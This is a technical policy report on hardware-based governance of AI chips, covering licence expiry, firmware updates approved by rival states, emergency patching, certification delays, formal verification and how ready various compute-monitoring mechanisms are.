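Short licences make an outage more serious. If every owner waited until the last day to renew, a three-day failure at the licensing authority would stop about 3,300 chips if licences lasted 90 days, and 43,000 if they lasted a week. Owners could avoid most of these stoppages by renewing a few days early. Petrie recommends that licences last at least several days, to leave time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a storage device if the network fails.

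Memory is another limit for chips that get their licence check through a firmware update. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip could record each used licence in its few spare fuses. At one fuse per licence, 100 spare fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply. It then wouldn't need to store a record of old licences, but it would need a way to send messages out.

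### Clocks and disconnected sites

The 90-day figure holds only if the chip can measure how much time has passed. The most direct way to do this is with a secure clock, which needs a battery to keep running when the server has no power. An error of a few minutes a year makes no difference to a 90-day licence, but the owner mustn't be able to set the clock back. As an extra safeguard, the chip could reject any clock time earlier than the date on the newest signed licence or update it has received.

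A chip without a secure clock can count its own clock cycles instead. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie and Aarne warn that, because this count measures use rather than time, an owner could secretly leave chips idle to save up permission for later. Owners could also stockpile unused licences. With one spare 90-day licence, an owner can ignore a patch for 180 days instead of 90. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

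Some data centres have no outside network connection, usually for security. Licences and updates can still reach them, because the signature protects the file however it is delivered. The owner could email a list of device numbers to the regulator and carry the licences in on a drive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licences as a "pause button" for AI development, also allows for physical delivery and manual renewal. Carrying in a drive every 90 days is a small chore, but doing it every week would be tiresome, and each visit is another chance to bring in malicious software.

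Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically lets data travel in only one direction. It could deliver frequent licences with no risk of data leaving by the same route. This works if the authority can prepare each licence from a device number and a serial number it already has. It doesn't work with Petrie's main design for the security blocks, because each block produces a random number that the authority needs first. At 16 bytes per block, a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes for each renewal. A cautious owner might also worry that some of those numbers contained stolen data, which would look the same as random numbers.

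### Releasing an update in stages

A faulty compulsory update could stop every chip that installs it. Software companies usually reduce this risk by releasing an update to a small group first, and the same approach suits monitors. A fault that affects one chip in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in a first group of 1,000 chips, and a 95% chance in a group of 3,000. If the update disables every chip that installs it, only the first group is affected.

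Chip-specific licences make it easy to stage an update, because the authority can require version 12 on some chips while still accepting version 11 on others. With expiring firmware, owners can install the new version at different times, but they all face the same deadline.

Staging an update that fixes a security flaw is risky, because the first group's patch can reveal the flaw to other owners, who can then exploit it before their own chips are updated. For a serious flaw, the manufacturer may be able to wait only two days after updating the first group before updating the rest. Under a treaty, the first group should include randomly chosen chips from every member, or members will suspect that somebody is testing risky updates on their chips first.

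### When the approvers can't agree

If the approvers can't agree on a new version before the old one expires, every device locks down. An approver could therefore demand concessions in exchange for its signature. Worse, according to Aarne and Petrie, a state that had found a way around its own monitors could refuse to sign further updates, which would stop everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

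Their solution is to let some of the approvers extend the life of the current version. If one signature is enough, no state can shut down the others by refusing to sign, but any state can keep the old rules in force by signing extensions. Requiring a majority prevents one state from doing this, but works badly when there are few approvers. With three rival blocs, a majority is two, so any two blocs could refuse an extension until the third gave in.

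An approver could also publicly sign a stricter version 13 and secretly extend version 12 for its own data centres. Rollback protection wouldn't help, because the chips there would never have installed version 13. The public log and serial-numbered signatures that could expose secret firmware should therefore cover extensions too.

An extension keeps the old version's flaws in use along with its rules. This is tolerable when the dispute is about a new rule and version 12 is sound, but if version 12 has a serious flaw, owners get another three months to exploit it. Extensions of about 30 days would limit the harm and still leave the approvers time to negotiate.

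### When an owner stalls or hides chips

Some treaties might not make updates compulsory and instead rely on attestation, with other states retaliating against any state that falls behind. Aarne and Petrie point out that rollback protection creates a problem here. If a new version contains a stricter rule, a state can delay installing it until its rivals have done so. The rivals can't return to the old version, so for a while only the state that waited can break the rule.

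Petrie and colleagues suggest a way around a similar problem, which arises when states each promise to bind their own chips to certain rules for a fixed time. The states could take turns binding a small share of their chips. If each turn covered 10%, a state that kept its promise would never be more than 10% of its chips ahead of one that stalled, and it could stop as soon as it noticed the stalling.

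A state can also claim that it has lost some chips, which is hard to disprove because nobody knows where all the chips are now. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

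Licences deal with hidden chips better than expiring firmware does. A hidden chip can install a published update as easily as any other chip, but it needs its own licence. If the authority stops issuing licences for the missing chips, those with 90-day licences will shut down long before the 290 days are up. To keep them running, a smuggler would have to keep making false applications, and weekly licences would give a regulator 52 of these a year to catch instead of four.

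Aarne and Petrie think that refusing licences could also rebuild trust after a genuine loss, as long as other states can verify the refusal. This is hard to verify if a licence from any one of several states is enough, because a government that had hidden the chips could license them itself.

### A guaranteed minimum

With a baseline ruleset, expiry limits the device to its guaranteed uses instead of locking it down. Petrie and colleagues point out that if those uses included running the most popular models, most of the chips that only run finished models might never need a licence. Owners would apply for one only when they wanted to develop something new. Disagreement among the approvers would then do much less damage, and a separate way to extend old firmware might be unnecessary.

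But the same paper acknowledges that nobody could reliably fix a bug in the baseline. An owner who wants to exploit the bug loses nothing by falling back to the baseline. If the approvers could replace the baseline without the owner's consent, they could also take away the uses it is supposed to guarantee.

The safest baseline is therefore one simple enough to get right the first time. A baseline that allows any work on a small cluster has to check how the chips are connected and how much data can leave, which takes a fair amount of code. Limiting each chip to a fixed fraction of its normal speed would be simpler. At 5%, an owner with 100,000 H100s could still reach 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months. At 1%, that would take nearly eight years, but the chips would be almost useless for ordinary work.

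Aarne and Petrie think baselines are too difficult for early versions of the technology and suggest adding them later. Until then, short extensions are the better choice, because the approvers can let a bad extension lapse but can't withdraw a bad baseline.

### Rules that can only loosen

Owners don't have to be forced to install updates that only loosen the rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine such a system being introduced after a major AI incident that convinced governments of the danger but left them unsure how great it was. The first rules would ban all work above a moderate amount of computation, and updates would add exceptions as experts found that particular workloads were safe. The restricted chips might go first to data centres that only run approved models.

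Updates could even add new restrictions, if owners also got something they wanted. For example, chips used for research could send an advanced model only to devices that can attest to running newer firmware with controls on how people use the model.

This arrangement still can't make anyone install a security patch that closes a loophole they find useful. Its starting limit also becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation.

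### The order of steps for an emergency patch

Petrie gives the core of an emergency procedure: fix the flaw, tell owners to update, raise the stored minimum, and confirm by attestation that it has gone up. Adding licences, approvers and a staged release gives this order:

1. The manufacturer confirms the flaw and works out what it undermines. If version 11 can falsify reports, the verifier stops relying on them. If it can skip the licence check, inspectors have to guard the chips in person.
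2. The licensing authority immediately starts issuing weekly licences in place of 90-day ones.
3. The manufacturer writes and tests version 12, and the approvers review and sign it.
4. A small random group of chips installs version 12 but leaves the stored minimum at 11.
5. If no serious fault appears, the manufacturer releases version 12 to everyone, and every new licence requires it.
6. Each chip raises its stored minimum to 12 after a short trial.
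7. The verifier asks every chip to attest to both its version and its stored minimum, and sends inspectors to those that don't answer.
8. The manufacturer replaces any keys that the flaw may have exposed, and the verifier re-examines old reports from version 11.

The minimum firmware version goes up after the patch has been tested on the first group of chips. If it went up earlier, a faulty patch would leave chips with no working version to return to. Chips get new keys after the patch is installed, because version 11 could expose those keys too.

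The second step can save weeks. If version 12 takes 30 days to write and approve, and the first group tests it for two days, the general release comes on day 32. The last 90-day licence dates from just before day 0, so it expires by day 90. If the authority had kept issuing 90-day licences until the release, some owners could have kept version 11 until day 122, 32 days longer. With weekly licences from the beginning, every licensed chip would need version 12 by day 39.

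However, owners would infer from a sudden switch to weekly licences that version 11 has a serious flaw, before there is a fix for it. The authority could hide the signal by also switching to weekly licences for a month or two at random times, though this would cause some unnecessary renewals.

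## Testing the design and re-certifying it after updates

Every emergency patch replaces firmware that outsiders may have spent months examining, so an assessor has to judge the update process as well as the monitor itself.

### Five ways to examine a monitor

Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to check a guarantee processor without trusting the companies that designed and made it. Assessors have five main methods:

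| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Open designs | Flaws or backdoors in the published circuits and code | Whether the factory made that design |
| Reproducible builds | Whether a firmware file came from the published source code | Whether the source code is secure |
| Inspecting randomly chosen chips | Whether those chips match the design | Rare alterations, or ones too subtle for the scan |
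| Duplicate processors from different makers | Whether one behaves differently from the others | Flaws in the code that they all run |
| Attacks by independent teams | That an attack works, and what it costs | That no other attack exists |

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file. An assessor can hash that file and compare the result with the hash in a chip's attestation to check that the chip loaded firmware built from the source code that experts read. But the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in 1984 that a rigged compiler can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source code. If everyone uses that compiler, they will all get the same compromised file, and the hashes will still match.

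For the hardware, Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. An alteration made at the factory may be much harder to see than a broken seal. Suppose 1% of chips contain a backdoor, and a scan reveals it only half the time. The chance that 300 scans all miss it is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%,

compared with 5% if scans always revealed it. Getting back to 5% would take about 600 scans. A detailed scan usually destroys the chip, so scanning 600 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $18 million. A separate guarantee processor would be much cheaper to sacrifice. The assessor should also choose the chips, because a dishonest manufacturer would supply clean ones.

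Duplicate processors can expose a backdoor while the accelerator is in use, not just during an inspection. But Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could sabotage the accelerator by making a compromised processor's output differ from the others'.

Tests with cooperative users are weak evidence that a design can resist attackers. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it on developers who disguise their training runs. Independent teams should run such tests and record how much each successful attack cost.

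Two teams working separately can also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds ten, and six are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that its ten are about half of the total. That would mean there are about 20 flaws, of which the teams have found 16. The true number is probably higher, since both teams will find the easy flaws first. If both rely on the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be even further below the true number.

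### A certificate covers one version

Makers of security hardware often seek certification under FIPS 140-3 or Common Criteria. FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a device that store keys, encrypt data and sign messages. An accredited laboratory tests the module, then NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, the manufacturer writes down what the product protects and against which threats, and a laboratory tests the product against that document.

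Common Criteria and FIPS both certify a particular version of a product. According to CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a Common Criteria certificate for version 1.0 doesn't apply to version 1.0.1. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), which the agency revised in August 2026, explains that a patched module isn't validated, while the original keeps its validation. So a chip with a known flaw can be certified when the repaired one isn't.

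US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* states that unvalidated cryptography counts as no protection. NIST nevertheless recommends patching first and getting the new version validated quickly afterwards, but leaves the decision to each organisation.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes a faster route for validating fixes to published vulnerabilities. The laboratory confirms that the manufacturer changed only what the fix required, then repeats the tests that the change affects and a reduced set of standard tests. The manufacturer doesn't have to meet most of the guidance issued since the original submission. The certificate continues to cover the flawed version until NIST validates the repaired one, at which point the flawed version normally loses its validation.

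Under the EU's Common Criteria scheme, a manufacturer can include its update process in the original certification, and the laboratory checks that the process works as described (EUR-Lex, 2025). A manufacturer that has done this can release a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory re-evaluates the product, provided that it submits the patch within five working days. A major change to fix a less serious flaw doesn't qualify.

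*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) has since revised the scheme, including the annex with these patching rules. It gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, similarly describes extending a certificate to an updated product without starting again.

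A FIPS certificate would cover only a compute monitor's cryptography. The monitor could sign its reports correctly and still miscount operations. If designers keep the monitoring code outside the certified module, they can update it without losing the certificate, but the certificate then provides no evidence about that code, which is the part most likely to need repair.

Rival states may also not trust a certificate from the US government. A treaty could copy the EU scheme's procedure for reviewing a certification body's work, which uses teams that include experts from at least two other countries' certification bodies.

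### How long a certificate takes

In September 2025, NIST's validation process had 236 modules in it and about 15 people working on them, according to Lawlor (2025). It had issued only seven validations in August and September. A security engine for Amazon's Nitro cards, the kind of network card that could contain a monitor, spent at least 377 days in the process, including 329 waiting for a review to start, according to its sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. An Intel module spent at least 341 days, including 250 in the queue, according to its own sec-certs entry. The reviews themselves took 48 and 91 days.

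The queue has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November 2026 has 182 modules. Of the 174 named, only 12 were waiting for a review to start, and eight of those had reached that stage within the previous month. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been there for 11 to 16 months.

Reviews still take months. According to Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, SafeLogic submitted a cryptographic module on 19 May and expected a certificate by the end of the year. On 24 November, 189 days later, NIST was still resolving comments on it. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviews have struggled to keep pace with faster software releases. They demonstrate a system that lets laboratories submit test evidence in a standard, machine-readable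 format.

NIST's list covers new products and larger changes, but not urgent patches, which go through separate, faster queues. These waits are therefore a rough upper limit on how long a patch might take.

Even so, a rule that chips may run only certified firmware would be a mistake. With firmware that expires every three months, a version that took 377 days to certify would be four releases out of date by the time it got its certificate. The wait would also leave flaws open. Under the earlier assumptions, updatable firmware has 0.2 serious flaws a year, and each takes 0.33 years to repair. Adding 377 days, or 1.03 years, gives an exposure of

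0.2 × (0.33 + 1.03) ≈ 0.27,

or 99 days a year. Fixed firmware is exposed for 68 days a year. Any certification delay longer than about seven months would make updatable firmware the more exposed of the two, even if nobody abused the update channel.

The verifier should therefore accept a patch once the approvers have signed it, and certification can follow. It should also stop accepting the flawed version, even if that version is still certified.

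### Proving that code is correct

A test tries some of the possible inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that code meets a specification for every input the proof covers. A computer program checks each step of the proof. If formal verification worked well enough, a monitor's firmware would need fewer fixes.

Formally verifying firmware can take a huge amount of work. Researchers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, with roughly 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a boot ROM of 2,000 lines would take between four and five person-years, and a monitor of 100,000 lines would take about 230.

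AI systems that write machine-checkable proofs could lower the cost of verification, though the saving depends on what a proof has to cover. Proving that a program has no memory errors is usually much easier than proving that a whole kernel behaves as specified, as the seL4 researchers did. The narrower proof still helps, because attackers often exploit memory errors to take control of a device. But it wouldn't rule out other faults, such as a monitor counting only half of an accelerator's operations.

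A proof about version 11 of the firmware doesn't automatically apply to version 12, and few manufacturers would spend years on a new proof for each quarterly release. If AI can write proofs quickly, re-certification could be faster, and approvers could require a new proof with every patch. They wouldn't have to trust the AI or the manufacturer, because each approver could run its own proof checker. They would still have to read the specification and make sure that it described what they wanted.

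A major limit of proofs is that they can't correct a wrong specification. Of the four security hardware flaws described earlier, a proof could have caught the one in Apple's boot ROM, which was a memory error. AMD's signature check used an unsuitable hash function, and Infineon's first library generated weak keys by design, so proofs that the code followed those designs would have succeeded. Infineon's second flaw leaked information through physical signals, which a proof that the code computes the right results doesn't cover.

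Proofs about code also assume that the hardware works. An attacker who disturbs a chip's power supply may make it skip a check, even if the code is correct. Petrie and Aarne note that designers often repeat important steps and compare the results to guard against this. Only a physical test can show how well this protects the chip, because a proof can show only that the code repeats the check.

Nvidia appears to have formally verified security logic on some of the small processors in its GPUs, according to Petrie and Aarne. Small, stable code like this is the best candidate for formal verification. Proofs would make serious flaws in it rarer, which would also strengthen the case for making it permanent. Formal verification is less useful for the logic that interprets AI workloads, because a proof that it recognised the training methods of 2026 wouldn't help if developers trained models differently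 in 2028.

### When AI finds the flaws

Automated tools can find some security flaws with little human help, and AI makes these tools more capable. Ansari cites research in which automated analysis rediscovered vulnerabilities that people had originally found by hand in protected environments on small chips.

Before manufacture, AI tools for finding vulnerabilities mainly help the defender, who can still correct the boot ROM at little cost. After manufacture, the code can't be changed but the tools keep improving, so a boot ROM finished in 2027 may have to withstand attackers using AI models from 2032.

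If AI tripled the rate at which people find serious flaws in both fixed and updatable firmware, the earlier assumptions would make updatable firmware safer as long as abusive updates were rarer than about one every ten years. Without that increase, they would have to be rarer than one every 31 years. Faster discovery therefore strengthens the case for updates, provided the manufacturer hears about the flaws promptly.

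AI also leaves less time to install a patch safely, because it can help attackers work out the flaw from the patch more quickly. In the emergency procedure, the first chips receive the patch on day 30, and the last ones with weekly licences have to install it by day 39. If working out an attack from the patch takes two weeks, no owner has time to use it. If AI cuts that to one day, some owners have eight days to use the attack. In eight days, 100,000 H100s can perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just over a quarter of a 10²⁶-operation training run. A million H100s could complete nearly three such runs.

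Manufacturers can use AI to write and test patches faster, but approvers need time to review them. That review could become the slowest part of a repair, so approvers should agree in advance which checks they will do before approving an urgent patch and which they can do afterward.

### How ready the technology is

Ansari reviewed published research on 20 ways to govern AI computing and rated how ready each one was in April 2026. Some appear more than once because simple versions are closer to use than secure ones:

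| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable: working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records; recognising AI training by cooperative users; rough power monitoring; analysis of chip trade data; physical inspections; cloud access controls; export controls; licensing based on companies' reports; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Recognising disguised training; identity checks on cloud customers; software location checks; chip registries; attestation based on commercial hardware; limits on cluster networks; wider controls on chip production |
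| Requires research and development: plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering; attestation of whole workloads; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; guarantee processors; attestation that can resist states; location checks built into hardware; off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative: no clear way to build it | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; network limits built into chips |

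Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because many states would object to it. When sources disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

The ratings summarize published evidence rather than new tests, and some of that evidence is out of date. The low rating for workload attestation rests partly on the claim that Nvidia's protection doesn't support several GPUs at once, but Vera Rubin now protects a rack of 72 GPUs. Some proposals may also be harder to build than they look. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each of Petrie's security blocks once designers add protection against power glitches and leaked signals.

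None of the 20 mechanisms is a process for approving and installing firmware, so a monitor built entirely from highly rated parts could still have an untested update system.

Petrie and Aarne's plan for a working flexHEG system, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million, has four projects:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Verified records of each workload's calculations and data transfers | About 24 |
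| Automatic checks of those records against the rules | 14 or more |

Together, these come to between 52 and 92 person-years, so a team of 25 could finish in about two to four years if the projects ran smoothly in parallel. The bottom of the budget range, $10 million, looks too low. It works out to about $190,000 for each of 52 person-years, and that has to pay for making and testing chips as well as for staff. The plan includes attacks by independent teams but doesn't estimate their cost separately, and it has no estimate for formal verification or certification.

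### Questions for an assessor

1. Can independent experts build the firmware from its source code and get the hash that the chips report? The system fails if the manufacturer withholds the code or can't explain a difference.
2. Do chips that the assessor chose at random match the published design? One unexplained alteration is a failure, even if the chip seems to work normally.
3. How much does it cost to defeat the first chip, and each one after that? The system fails if an owner could defeat enough chips for a forbidden training run at a cost below what the run is worth.
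4. How long does a harmless patch take to reach 99% of chips in an unannounced drill? It is too long if an owner could complete a forbidden run in the meantime, or if chips have to wait for a new certificate.
5. What could someone with enough stolen keys to approve an update do? The system fails if they could permanently disable the chips or prevent them from returning to clean firmware.
6. Which claims about the code have proofs, and who checked the specifications? A proof isn't enough if its specification leaves out something the verifier relies on, such as an accurate count of operations.
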